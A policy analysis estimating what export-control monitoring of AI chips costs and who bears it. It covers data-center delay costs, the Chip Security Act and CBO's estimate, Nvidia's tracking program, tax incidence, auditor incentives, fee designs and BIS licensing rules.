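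A new data center may have to wait for inspectors to approve its monitoring equipment. The Carnegie model can be used to estimate the cost of that delay. It adds up the costs, taxes and revenue of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center over 12 years, plus its value at the end of that period, and discounts future money by about 6% a year. A US data center of this kind is worth roughly $10 billion, and opening it a year late lowers that value by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity would lower it by less.

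A loss of just over $500 million a year averages about $1.4 million a day. Two days of delay at one data center would therefore cost about $2.8 million, more than the $2.5 million that Aarne and Grunewald estimate for a year of location inspections of a million chips.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a delay pushes the whole $10 billion a year into the future, at 6% it is worth $566 million less today. The match is worse for other delays:

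| Delay | Loss in the Carnegie model | Model loss per day | Loss from discounting $10 billion at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.95 million | $145 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $1.93 million | $287 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $1.49 million | $566 million |
| 1.5 years | $877 million | $1.60 million | $837 million |

The model's loss per day varies erratically because the model discounts money in whole years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this an artifact and explain that one more month of delay can move chip purchases worth billions of dollars into the following year, which makes the data center look more valuable. They also warn that revenue is much less certain than costs, and that the value at the end of the 12 years depends on a simple multiple of earnings.

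The cost of a real delay would also depend on when it happened. A week spent checking monitoring equipment costs almost nothing if the data center is still waiting for a grid connection, but chips that are installed and ready to run lose value while they sit idle. In the model, revenue reaches nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $6.6 million a day, so an unexpected delay late in the project could cost several times the average.

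At 2 kilowatts per chip, ten million chips need about 20 gigawatts, the equivalent of 200 of these data centers. If monitoring delayed each data center by a week once every four years, at a loss of $1.5 million a day each, the losses would average $525 million a year, nearly doubling the low total. Much of this loss looks avoidable, since a typical US project takes about two years from approval to first operation, long enough to approve the monitoring equipment during construction.

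### Secrets, lost sales and hidden chips

The budget covers some protection of trade secrets, such as guards for the trusted chips, but not the damage if a secret gets out. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its developer (an invented figure) and inspections add a 0.1% chance of theft each year. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, or $100 million if the added chance is 1%. For a developer with several valuable models, the expected loss could exceed the cost of the inspectors at its sites.

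Wary customers might also buy elsewhere. If designers lost 1% of the $500 billion in sales, they would lose $5 billion, or $1.25 billion a year over four years. This probably overstates the current risk, because AI companies want more chips than they can get, so another buyer would likely take any chips a wary customer refused. Alternatives are also limited for now. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. The risk would grow if supply caught up with demand.

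Monitoring could also bring financial gains. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips are used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could sell more. IAPS makes a similar argument for location checks. Nobody has estimated the extra sales, but winning back a fairly small market could pay for location checks many times over.

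The budget also covers only chips that inspectors know about. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Finding hidden chips would take intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. They don't estimate what any of this would cost, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish their costs.

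## Making chipmakers pay

A charge on the companies that design AI chips would be the easiest to collect because there are so few of them. These companies also control what goes into their chips. For example, only Nvidia can sign new firmware for an H100, so only Nvidia can add a location check to it, even if someone else pays for the programming.

Chipmakers can probably afford the cost, too. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At that margin, a $50,000 chip brings in $37,500 more than it costs to make, though that money also has to cover research and other expenses. Under the earlier budget for ten million chips, checking a chip's location would cost $13 to $98 over four years, less than 0.3% of the $37,500. Also checking what the chip computes would bring the total to between $220 and $1,660, or 0.6% to 4.4%.

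The US government has already tried a far bigger charge. The Trump administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. On a chip with a hypothetical price of $30,000, that would be $7,500. The arrangement seems to have raised very little. Beijing refused to let Chinese companies buy the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centers at near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

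A levy on all sales would bring in steadier revenue, but still not steady enough to pay inspectors' salaries by itself. If chips last four years, maintaining a fleet of ten million takes 2.5 million replacements a year, and a levy of $13 to $98 on each would cover the location budget. If sales halved for two years, the levy would fall short by a full year's budget, so the inspectorate would need at least that much in reserve. Such slumps are common in the industry. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes how boom-and-bust cycles cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main companies today.

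Congress is considering a different approach, in which companies would secure their exported chips at their own expense and pay no levy.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered AI chip before export. The department would also have had to study ways to check what chips compute ("workload verification methods") and ways to alter illegally acquired chips.

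The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a text of the Act as an addition to the annual defense bill. This text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is looser than Cotton's. It gives the department a year, and it lets companies satisfy the rule in several ways:

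| Permitted mechanism | Who would probably pay first |
|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site | The exporter or the buyer, depending on who hires the auditor |
| Regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips | The company making the statement, usually the operator |
| Location checks that use a trusted landmark server | The chipmaker, for firmware and servers |
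| Other methods that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

The right-hand column is an inference, because the amendment does not specify who should pay. It requires chips to "be secured" when they go abroad, and the department would have to clarify in its regulations which companies are responsible. The option of a company statement would mostly help large American cloud companies. They would have to keep secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal, but many already do. A small foreign cloud company would usually have to accept visits or location checks.

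The June text covers only location and drops the study of workload verification. The department could not use the Act to require an off-switch or a location check that needs new hardware. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to companies that fabricate chips without designing them. TSMC, where the supply chain is most concentrated, would therefore not have to install any mechanism, though the department could still ask it for information.

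Before writing the rule, the department would have to analyze the potential costs and recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms. Its report would be due after 210 days and its proposed rule after 270, which leaves companies two months to respond to the cost figures before they see a draft. Later reviews would estimate how each method affects a chip's performance and how much it would cost to defeat that method on a large scale. These estimates would help show whether a method is worth its cost. A check that costs $20 per chip is worthwhile if smugglers have to spend $5,000 per chip to get around it, but not if they can do so for $5.

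The Act was not law in early December 2026. The full House had passed its defense bill by mid-October and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Reports differ on whether the Senate's version included the Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that it did by November 11, and that the administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers without endorsing them. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the Act as one of three bills that senators might include.

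The House and Senate were still negotiating the final defense bill in late November. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave odds as high as 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. If the Act fails this year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which meets on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker then, supports the Act.

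### What the $12 million estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), appears to put a low price on the bill. CBO examined the version that the House committee approved in March and expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. That comes to $2.4 million a year, and $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031 because CBO assumes spending for only part of the first year.

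CBO's estimate of ten people is close to the middle of the 6 to 14 that Aarne and Grunewald thought BIS would need to supervise private export auditors. CBO's ten would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress, but CBO does not list visits to data centers among their duties. Congress would have to appropriate the money each year, because the bill would bring in almost no revenue.

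CBO also judged that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year. That figure is the 2026 threshold under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which requires CBO to tell Congress whether the cost of a bill's mandates on private companies would exceed it. The mandates CBO counted could therefore cost companies $200 million a year or only $200,000.

Those duties do not include installing the security mechanisms. Exporters already need a license to sell advanced AI chips abroad, with no legal presumption that BIS will approve it. CBO therefore does not treat a new license condition as a mandate, however much it costs to meet. The mandate it did count falls on companies that need no license but help to produce, sell or transfer AI chips. They would have to give the Commerce Department, on request, information that CBO expects them to have at hand.

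If the department required exporters to fit a $1,000 device to each of a million chips a year, companies would spend $1 billion annually, but CBO could still report that the private mandate cost less than $214 million. The estimate also omits sales lost to license refusals, although CBO expects the bill to increase refusals.

The earlier location budget gives a rough idea of the missing amount. For ten million chips, the firmware, servers, visits and follow-up on failed checks came to between $30 million and $207 million a year, which is 12 to 86 times what CBO expects BIS to spend. The bill would apply only to exported chips, so the real figure should be lower. Compliance may still be cheap compared with the price of the chips, but the evidence for that comes from the IAPS estimates, not CBO.

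### What Nvidia has agreed to pay for

Nvidia started some of this work before Congress required it. In late 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips. According to TechRound, customers choose whether to install it, and its location checks run through Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said it could not control a machine through the software.

Joining Fleet Intelligence has become less optional. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) relays an early-November Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to get official partner status, which brings preferential access to scarce chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia went further on November 30. It will require some non-US cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the tool, so that BIS can verify their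 chips in audits, and it will check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures.

Assuming that Nvidia does not charge for the tool or the visits, the costs divide roughly like this:

| Item | Nvidia's cost | Customer's cost |
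|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence software | Writing and updating it | Installing it, testing its security, keeping it running |
| Servers that time replies | Buying and running them | None |
| Checks after delivery | Inspectors and travel | Staff to escort them, any downtime |
| BIS audits | Support for the tool | Time to answer questions and produce records |
| Compliance management | A chief compliance officer and a new national security team | Its own compliance staff |
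| Refusal to take part | A lost sale | Lost access to Nvidia's chips |

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, about 1% of the Nvidia chips in Epoch's count. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If Nvidia ran one, it would pay $25 to $125 per chip a year until more chips joined. Visiting data centers at the rate Aarne and Grunewald propose would add 84 trips a year for 100,000 chips, at a total cost of about $250,000 to $1.7 million.

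Customers would pay much less in total. Suppose 20 companies each own 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, and each has an engineer earning $200,000 a year who spends one month a year on the software and the audits. Together they would spend about $330,000 a year, and Nvidia would bear roughly nine-tenths of the cost or more. But smaller customers would pay more per chip, because the engineer's month costs nearly $17,000 however many chips the company owns. That is about $3 per chip for a company with 5,000 chips and $83 for one with 200.

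Nvidia's public position on smuggling changed in the same weeks. In early October, it described the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists as "insignificant", Infobae reports. On December 1, in a closed-door interview with House members, chief executive Jensen Huang admitted that Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, said afterwards that Huang had softened his opposition to anti-smuggling legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Two days after the interview, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that there were "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). He placed the smuggling "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

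Huang meant this as a defense, and it identifies a weakness in making the chipmaker responsible, because Nvidia may never have dealt with the company that ends up with the chip. It also supports location checks, which work no matter how many times the chip has changed hands.

A chipmaker may also lack the power and the incentive to inspect its customers properly. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Nvidia could refuse future sales, but it had no legal power to enter the building and count the chips it had already sold. It also earns money from every sale, including those to smugglers. The clothing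 brand in Palmarozzo's study was checking its suppliers, whereas Nvidia would be inspecting its customers and could lose revenue if it found a problem. It would make more sense for Nvidia to fund the inspections and for BIS to choose the inspectors.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups say that the technology must be validated on a global scale before the law requires it, that many data centers have no outside network connection, and that tracking could make American chips less competitive.

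CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal from an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers each of these objections. On feasibility, it quotes Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100s. It also calls the demand for global validation circular, because nobody can test the technology globally while the industry opposes deploying it. Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia also suggests that the technology is feasible, though he told MIT Technology Review that the company never put anything in writing.

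It is hard to argue that the check is infeasible now that Nvidia requires the same kind from its own customers. A better objection is that it is untested against smugglers who want to fool it. The tool is on 100,000 chips, but it was installed by customers who want to stay on good terms with their supplier.

The Act allows other mechanisms for data centers without a connection, as supporters point out, but these could cost more. With visits at $20,000 each, an operator of 5,000 unconnected chips could expect about four visits a year at the IAPS rate, or $84,000. If connected, the same chips would add almost nothing to the cost of an existing server network. If the exporter passed the auditors' bill to the operator, the operator would pay for keeping its chips offline.

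On competitiveness, CAIS Action Fund and IAPS both argue that location checks would let the United States allow more exports. The June text would require the department to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but would not require it to relax them. In November 2026 BIS tightened licensing for Southeast Asia just as Nvidia was extending its tracking there, so companies have reason to doubt that accepting checks will make exporting easier.

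Some foreign buyers may also worry about future requirements. Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they could connect. The current Act does not allow the department to require this kind of control on a chip's operation, and it would cost much more to secure than a location check.

### How much buyers would end up paying

If a chipmaker has to spend another $100 on each chip, it will try to raise its price. The share of the $100 that buyers end up paying, called the pass-through, depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure this response as elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1%.

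In a competitive market, let p be the price that buyers pay and t the charge, so that sellers keep p − t. The price settles where the quantity demanded, D(p), equals the quantity supplied, S(p − t). If the charge rises by a small amount dt, the two stay equal only if D′ × dp = S′ × (dp − dt), where D′ and S′ are the slopes of demand and supply. Rearranging gives dp/dt = S′ / (S′ − D′). For a small charge, that is the same as:

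buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

with both elasticities as positive numbers. Whichever side finds it harder to change its plans pays more.

Suppose a monopolist can sell Q chips at a price of a − bQ each, and each chip costs c to make. Its profit, (a − bQ − c) × Q, is highest when the price is (a + c)/2. A charge of t per chip raises the cost to c + t and the price by t/2, so buyers pay half of the charge.

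If factories cannot make any more chips, and the price is already as high as it can go without leaving chips unsold, the seller cannot raise it at all. The seller then bears the whole charge. For a $100 charge, with invented elasticities, the results are:

| Market | Increase in price | Seller's loss on each chip sold |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive, supply elasticity 0.2, demand elasticity 0.8 | $20 | $80 |
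| Competitive, supply elasticity 2, demand elasticity 0.8 | $71 | $29 |
| Monopoly with linear demand and constant cost | $50 | $50 |
| Fixed supply and a market-clearing price | $0 | $100 |

The monopolist is worse off than the table suggests. A chip that sells for $50,000 and costs $12,500 to make fits the formula if a is $87,500. The $100 charge would raise the price to $50,050, leaving the seller to absorb the other $50, and would reduce sales by about 0.13%. Each lost sale would have earned roughly $37,500, so the lost sales would cost the seller about another $50 for every chip it originally sold. Its profit would fall by about $100 per chip, even though buyers would pay half of the charge.

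All of this applies to costs that rise with each chip sold, such as visits or a levy. Spending $1 million on firmware doesn't change the price at which Nvidia earns the most, so in the short run the company would earn $1 million less.

In 2026, the case of fixed supply looked closest to the truth. CNAS describes chip supply as inelastic in the short term. TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines had been running near or above planned capacity since late 2025, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027. The H100 rented for more than it had several years earlier, when normally it would have become cheaper as it aged. If chipmakers were pricing chips as high as buyers would accept, a charge on every chip would have come almost entirely out of their profits.

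Chipmakers may not have been charging as much as buyers would pay. CNAS reports that TSMC reserved capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it feared that demand for AI chips would not last. If Nvidia also keeps its prices below the maximum to maintain good relations, it has customers waiting who would pay $100 more, and it could pass on the entire charge without losing a sale. A seller with long-term contracts, however, may be unable to change its prices until those contracts end. We can't tell whether Nvidia charges the maximum without its contract prices, which are private.

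The Chip Security Act would also apply only to exports, which changes who pays because Nvidia can sell its chips to other buyers, even though it cannot quickly make more. When uncertainty over US rules held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips with confirmed orders from American companies.

Suppose exports are 30% of sales (an invented share), total supply is fixed, prices clear the market, and buyers at home and abroad respond alike. A $100 charge on each exported chip would make Nvidia send more chips to American buyers until it earned the same per chip from either group. The export price would rise by $70 and the American price would fall by $30. After paying the charge, Nvidia would earn $30 less on every chip, whether sold at home or abroad, and its total loss would equal the full amount of the charge.

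These shares will change as new factories open. With more capacity, supply responds more to price, and buyers pay a larger share of any charge. If a government imposed a levy in 2026 because chipmakers could absorb it, AI developers might be paying most of it by 2030.

### Chipmakers beyond the rule's reach

A US law can make Nvidia pay for monitoring, but not Huawei when a Chinese factory makes its chips for a Chinese data center. According to the Business Times, the strongest argument against the whole group of chip bills is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve. That argument is about sales bans and is much weaker against monitoring. Location checks would add at most 0.2% to the cost of a $50,000 chip. Few buyers would change suppliers over that, but a buyer might if they suspected that the checks were a form of American surveillance.

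Under the June text, the Commerce Department would assess foreign competitors every year and could waive the requirements. It would first have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had failed to solve the problem. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before granting a waiver. Chipmakers could not count on a waiver under such strict conditions. The gap would be more serious for a treaty, because closing it would require China to impose matching costs on Huawei and let others verify that it had.

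The Act would only partly cover chips that are already abroad. It would apply when an owner re-exports a chip or transfers it within a country, so an older chip could come under the rule if its owner resold it. The chipmaker has no part in that sale and earns nothing from it, and the department would have to decide whether the seller, the buyer or the chipmaker pays for the check.

Small designers would have the opposite problem, since the rule would apply to them but they would have few chips over which to spread its cost. For a company with 10,000 chips abroad, $1 million of firmware would cost $100 per chip, and its own server network would add $250 to $1,250 per chip every year. Cotton's original bill, which required location verification on every chip, could have forced small designers to pay for both. The June text would let them use audits instead. At the IAPS rate, 10,000 chips need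 eight or nine visits a year, which would cost about $17 per chip annually even at $20,000 a visit. A server network shared by all designers could be even cheaper, because the same servers can time any company's chips.

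## Making compute buyers and data-center operators pay

An operator can rent a chip out for years, so charging operators could bring in money even when sales of new chips slump.

A government could require each buyer to hire an approved auditor. It could instead collect a fee for each chip, or for each unit of computing power, and pay inspectors from a common fund. Or it could make monitoring a condition of buying, so that companies that accept it need fewer licenses or get them faster.

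### Hiring an export auditor

Aarne and Grunewald propose that the importer choose an auditing firm, agree on a price and sign a contract. BIS would accredit the firm beforehand and approve its audit plan. The auditor would check where the chips are and who uses them, but not what they compute, and would report any sign of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

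BIS could write this requirement into individual licenses. It could also create a license exception that lets exporters ship without a license if the buyer has an approved auditor. Buyers would then have a reason to pay for the audits, because they would get their chips with less paperwork. The audit contract could also give the auditor a right to enter the building. Nvidia apparently lacked that right when it tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments.

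The main advantage of having importers pay auditing firms for inspections is that the number of inspectors could grow with the number of chips. BIS can hire only as many people as Congress funds, whereas auditing firms could hire more whenever exports grew, because importers would be paying them more.

BIS's own work would be harder to scale. Aarne and Grunewald would have 6 to 14 BIS staff run the program, and they point out that BIS already does similar work in its Validated End-User program, which vets foreign companies, reads their reports and arranges site visits. But the team could be overwhelmed as exports grew. One million chips would require 840 visits a year, giving a team of six 140 visit reports per person. Ten million chips would mean 1,400 reports per person, or more than six every working day, and even a team of 14 would have 600 each. The Inspector General found that BIS left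 cases open for months when it had far fewer checks to process, so a larger audit market would need a larger BIS team too. A surcharge on audits could pay for it, though Congress would probably have to authorize one.

### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

An auditor who reports missing chips may lose the client, and perhaps other clients who hear about it. Competition between auditors should lower prices, as Aarne and Grunewald expect, but it could also reward firms that rarely find problems.

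Suppose an operator with 5,000 chips pays its auditor $84,000 a year, and the auditor can keep the contract for another five years by ignoring a diversion. The auditor would gain $420,000 by staying silent. If BIS has a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $8.4 million for the expected fine to outweigh that gain. With a 25% chance, a fine of $1.7 million would be enough. A smuggler could also offer the auditor a bribe, since 5,000 chips at $50,000 each are worth $250 million.

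Good evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports on a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. A control group of plants kept that system. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies went back to check a random sample of the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors in this group also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

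Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. Auditors working under the new rules were more truthful and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that the new rules led plants to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed. A government that created a central fund but still let operators pick their auditors might get a much smaller improvement. A false chip count is also easier to prove than a false emissions reading. An auditor can misreport emissions slightly and blame the instrument, but one who reports 1,000 chips when only 900 are present has to invent 100 serial numbers. However, much more money is at stake with chips, and BIS would have to arrange repeat checks in many countries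 rather than in one Indian state.

### Paying auditors without rewarding silence

BIS could keep private auditors but assign them at random from the firms accredited in the region, instead of letting the operator choose. Each assignment could last for one visit or one year. A one-year assignment that the operator cannot renew looks like a sensible compromise between the auditor's independence and its knowledge of the site.

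The operator would pay into a fund, which would pay every auditor a fixed price. BIS would have to set that price, because operators would no longer shop around. Auditors could still profit from using cheaper methods, since they would keep whatever they saved. They could also save money by opening fewer servers than they had promised, so a fixed price works only if someone checks the audits.

Repeating 10% of the visits would mean 84 extra visits a year per million chips. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $1.7 million, or $1.68 per chip. An auditor who hid a problem at one site would have a 10% chance of a repeat visit there, and hiding problems at ten sites would raise the chance that at least one of them is revisited to 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Auditors who lied regularly would therefore probably get caught.

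The second team would have to arrive within days, because if it found 100 chips missing three months later, the first auditor could claim they had disappeared in the meantime. BIS could make that excuse harder to use by requiring auditors to upload serial numbers and the chips' signed identity messages during each visit. It could also test auditors by asking a cooperative operator to secretly remove a few servers before an audit.

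A large testing company has a reputation and many other contracts to lose, so the threat of losing its accreditation might be enough to keep it honest. A small firm set up to approve a smuggler's data center would have much less to lose. BIS could require every auditor to post a bond, forfeited if the auditor files a false report, but a bond of several million dollars would also keep out honest small firms. Bonuses should depend on whether a repeat check confirms the report, because a bonus for each violation found would encourage auditors to accuse honest operators.

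### Three ways to calculate a fee

When operators pay into a common fund, the fee formula determines which of them subsidize the others. Suppose a small operator has 1,000 Nvidia H100s and a large one has 100,000 newer B200s, each at a single site. Inspectors check only where the chips are, visiting the small site five times a year and the large one 12 times. Each visit takes 96 working hours (three people for four days) and costs $20,000, so the fund needs $340,000 a year.

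A government could charge the same amount for every chip, split the bill according to inspection hours, or charge by computing power. US export rules already have a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives about 36,000 for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300. A government could calculate the fee from the manufacturer's performance claims, without knowing what the operator does with the chips.

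If inspectors also had to check what the chips compute, the large site would need the resident team described earlier, which would cost $3.75 million a year and could also count the servers. The small site would need visits from traveling specialists, costing $114,000 on top of its $100,000 for location visits. Equipment and trusted chips would cost extra at both sites.

| Yearly fee | Location only: 1,000 H100s | Location only: 100,000 B200s | Location plus use: 1,000 H100s | Location plus use: 100,000 B200s |
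|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every chip | $3,400 | $336,600 | $39,000 | $3.92 million |
| By computing power | $1,500 | $338,500 | $17,000 | $3.95 million |
| By inspection hours or staff cost | $100,000 | $240,000 | $214,000 | $3.75 million |

The small operator benefits most from a fee based on computing power, partly because its chips are older. The large operator does best when each pays for its own inspections. For location checks, this arrangement would cost the small operator $100 per chip and the large one $2.40.

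A flat fee adds about $97,000 to the large operator's bill for location checks, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips. But the subsidy grows quickly if there are many small sites. With 100 small operators for every large one, the visits would cost $10.24 million, and a flat fee would be about $51 per chip. The large operator would then pay $5.1 million for inspections that cost $240,000, or $7.1 million if the fee were based on computing power.

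A mixed fee would be fairer. If every site paid $50,000 and the fund charged the rest of the bill at an equal rate per chip, each small operator would pay about $76,000 and the large one $2.6 million. The small sites would still receive a subsidy, but it would cover only about a quarter of their inspection costs.

An operator that pays inspectors by the hour has a reason to keep its records in order, but also to hurry the inspection. An auditor that keeps the hourly fee may work slowly. A fee based on computing power would bear little relation to the cost of counting chips, since a B300 has 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100 but also has just one serial number to check. Such a fee would suit a treaty that limits how much computing a developer can use, because the operators with the most capacity would pay the most.

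Collecting the fee when a chip is sold would make it harder for owners to avoid paying by hiding chips, since the seller also has a record of the sale. For chips already installed, the government could waive the first year's fee for owners who declare them and charge several years' fees for any undeclared chips it finds.

### Exempting small users

Small buyers usually ask for exemptions, and the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a generous one. The rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies in many countries each import up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) of chips a year without a license. Burga calculates in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that this was about 1,700 H100s, worth $42.5 million. The rule didn't limit how many companies in a country could use the exemption, and a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few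 thousand dollars.

Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 H100s in countries where diversion seemed likely. Someone who wanted 17,000 chips would then have needed 85 shell companies instead of ten. At $3,000 each, the companies would have cost $255,000 and the chips would have been worth $425 million, so the lower limit would have done little to make smuggling more expensive. It might still have helped, because 85 companies leave more records and make more mistakes than ten.

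BIS abolished this exemption in November 2026, but fee schemes will face the same problem. It is safer to exempt small operators from the fee but still register and inspect them. Their share of the total fees would usually be small. If exempt operators owned 5% of all chips, a flat fee for everyone else would rise by about 5.3%.

A sudden cutoff, though, would give operators a strong incentive to stop just below it or put further chips in another company's name. With a fee of $50 per chip and an exemption for operators with fewer than 1,000 chips, buying the thousandth chip would add $50,000 to an operator's yearly bill. If everyone's first 1,000 chips were free instead, each chip after that would add only $50. Companies with the same owner would have to share one allowance.

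### Easier licenses in return for monitoring

Some buyers might accept monitoring voluntarily if it got them chips sooner. The United States tried a version of this in October 2024, when BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the Validated End-User program to data centers. Exporters could ship chips to approved operators under a general authorization, without a separate license for each shipment. To qualify, an operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

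The operator would bear most of the cost, but faster approval could save it a lot of money. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt data center holds about 50,000 chips, and checking their location with visits would cost about $840,000 a year on the cautious budget. In the Carnegie model, one day of delay costs such a data center around $1.5 million to $2 million, so getting a license one day earlier could cover more than a year of visits. Checking both location and use, at the earlier estimate of $55 to $415 per chip, would cost as much as about two days to two weeks of delay. Faster approval saves this money only if the building is ready and only the chips are missing.

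Burga would offer a similar bargain for the chips themselves. Buyers in higher-risk countries could import more than 200 H100-equivalents a year without a license if the chips had approved security features. Location checks would count toward approval after 60 days, and features that reduce a chip's performance after misuse would count after ten months. The chipmaker would have to prove to BIS that the features worked, so it would pay for the testing, while its customers would get a higher import limit.

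Burga cites a 2016 rule as a precedent. It eased export restrictions on sensitive data if companies encrypted the data to a set standard, and all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet it. That is encouraging, but customers had a reason to want encryption even without the rule, because it protects their secrets. Location checks mostly benefit the government, so companies will accept them only as long as the easier license is worth having.

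Operators also have to believe that the offer will last. BIS removed the data-center authorization in November 2026, just over two years after creating it, although the general Validated End-User program still exists. Any operator that had invested in meeting the requirements lost that route to easier imports. The next offer will have to be more generous, or written into law, to persuade operators to make a similar investment.

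Burga would not extend the bargain to China or Russia, since a determined government might defeat the security features. In January 2026, though, BIS (2026) agreed to consider, case by case, licenses for H200-class chips going to China if applicants met certain conditions. Conditional access suits companies that want to keep buying American chips better than it suits a state that wants to break the rules.

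### The November 2026 remote-access rule

US rules had long prevented Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but many could still rent them in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an attempt to stop this. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Suppliers need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

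National Law Review calculates that the limit of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without reaching the limit at any of them.

The supplier cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. It must get information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. In practice, operators that want to buy chips will have to pay for customer checks, and doing so will not make a license easier to get.

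Data-center operators also need a license if they start renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies after their chips arrive, even if they had no part in importing the chips. Those that were already renting out this much have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS also claims that suppliers have needed a license since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of these past arrangements contestable, so some operators may have to pay legal bills as well as handle new paperwork.

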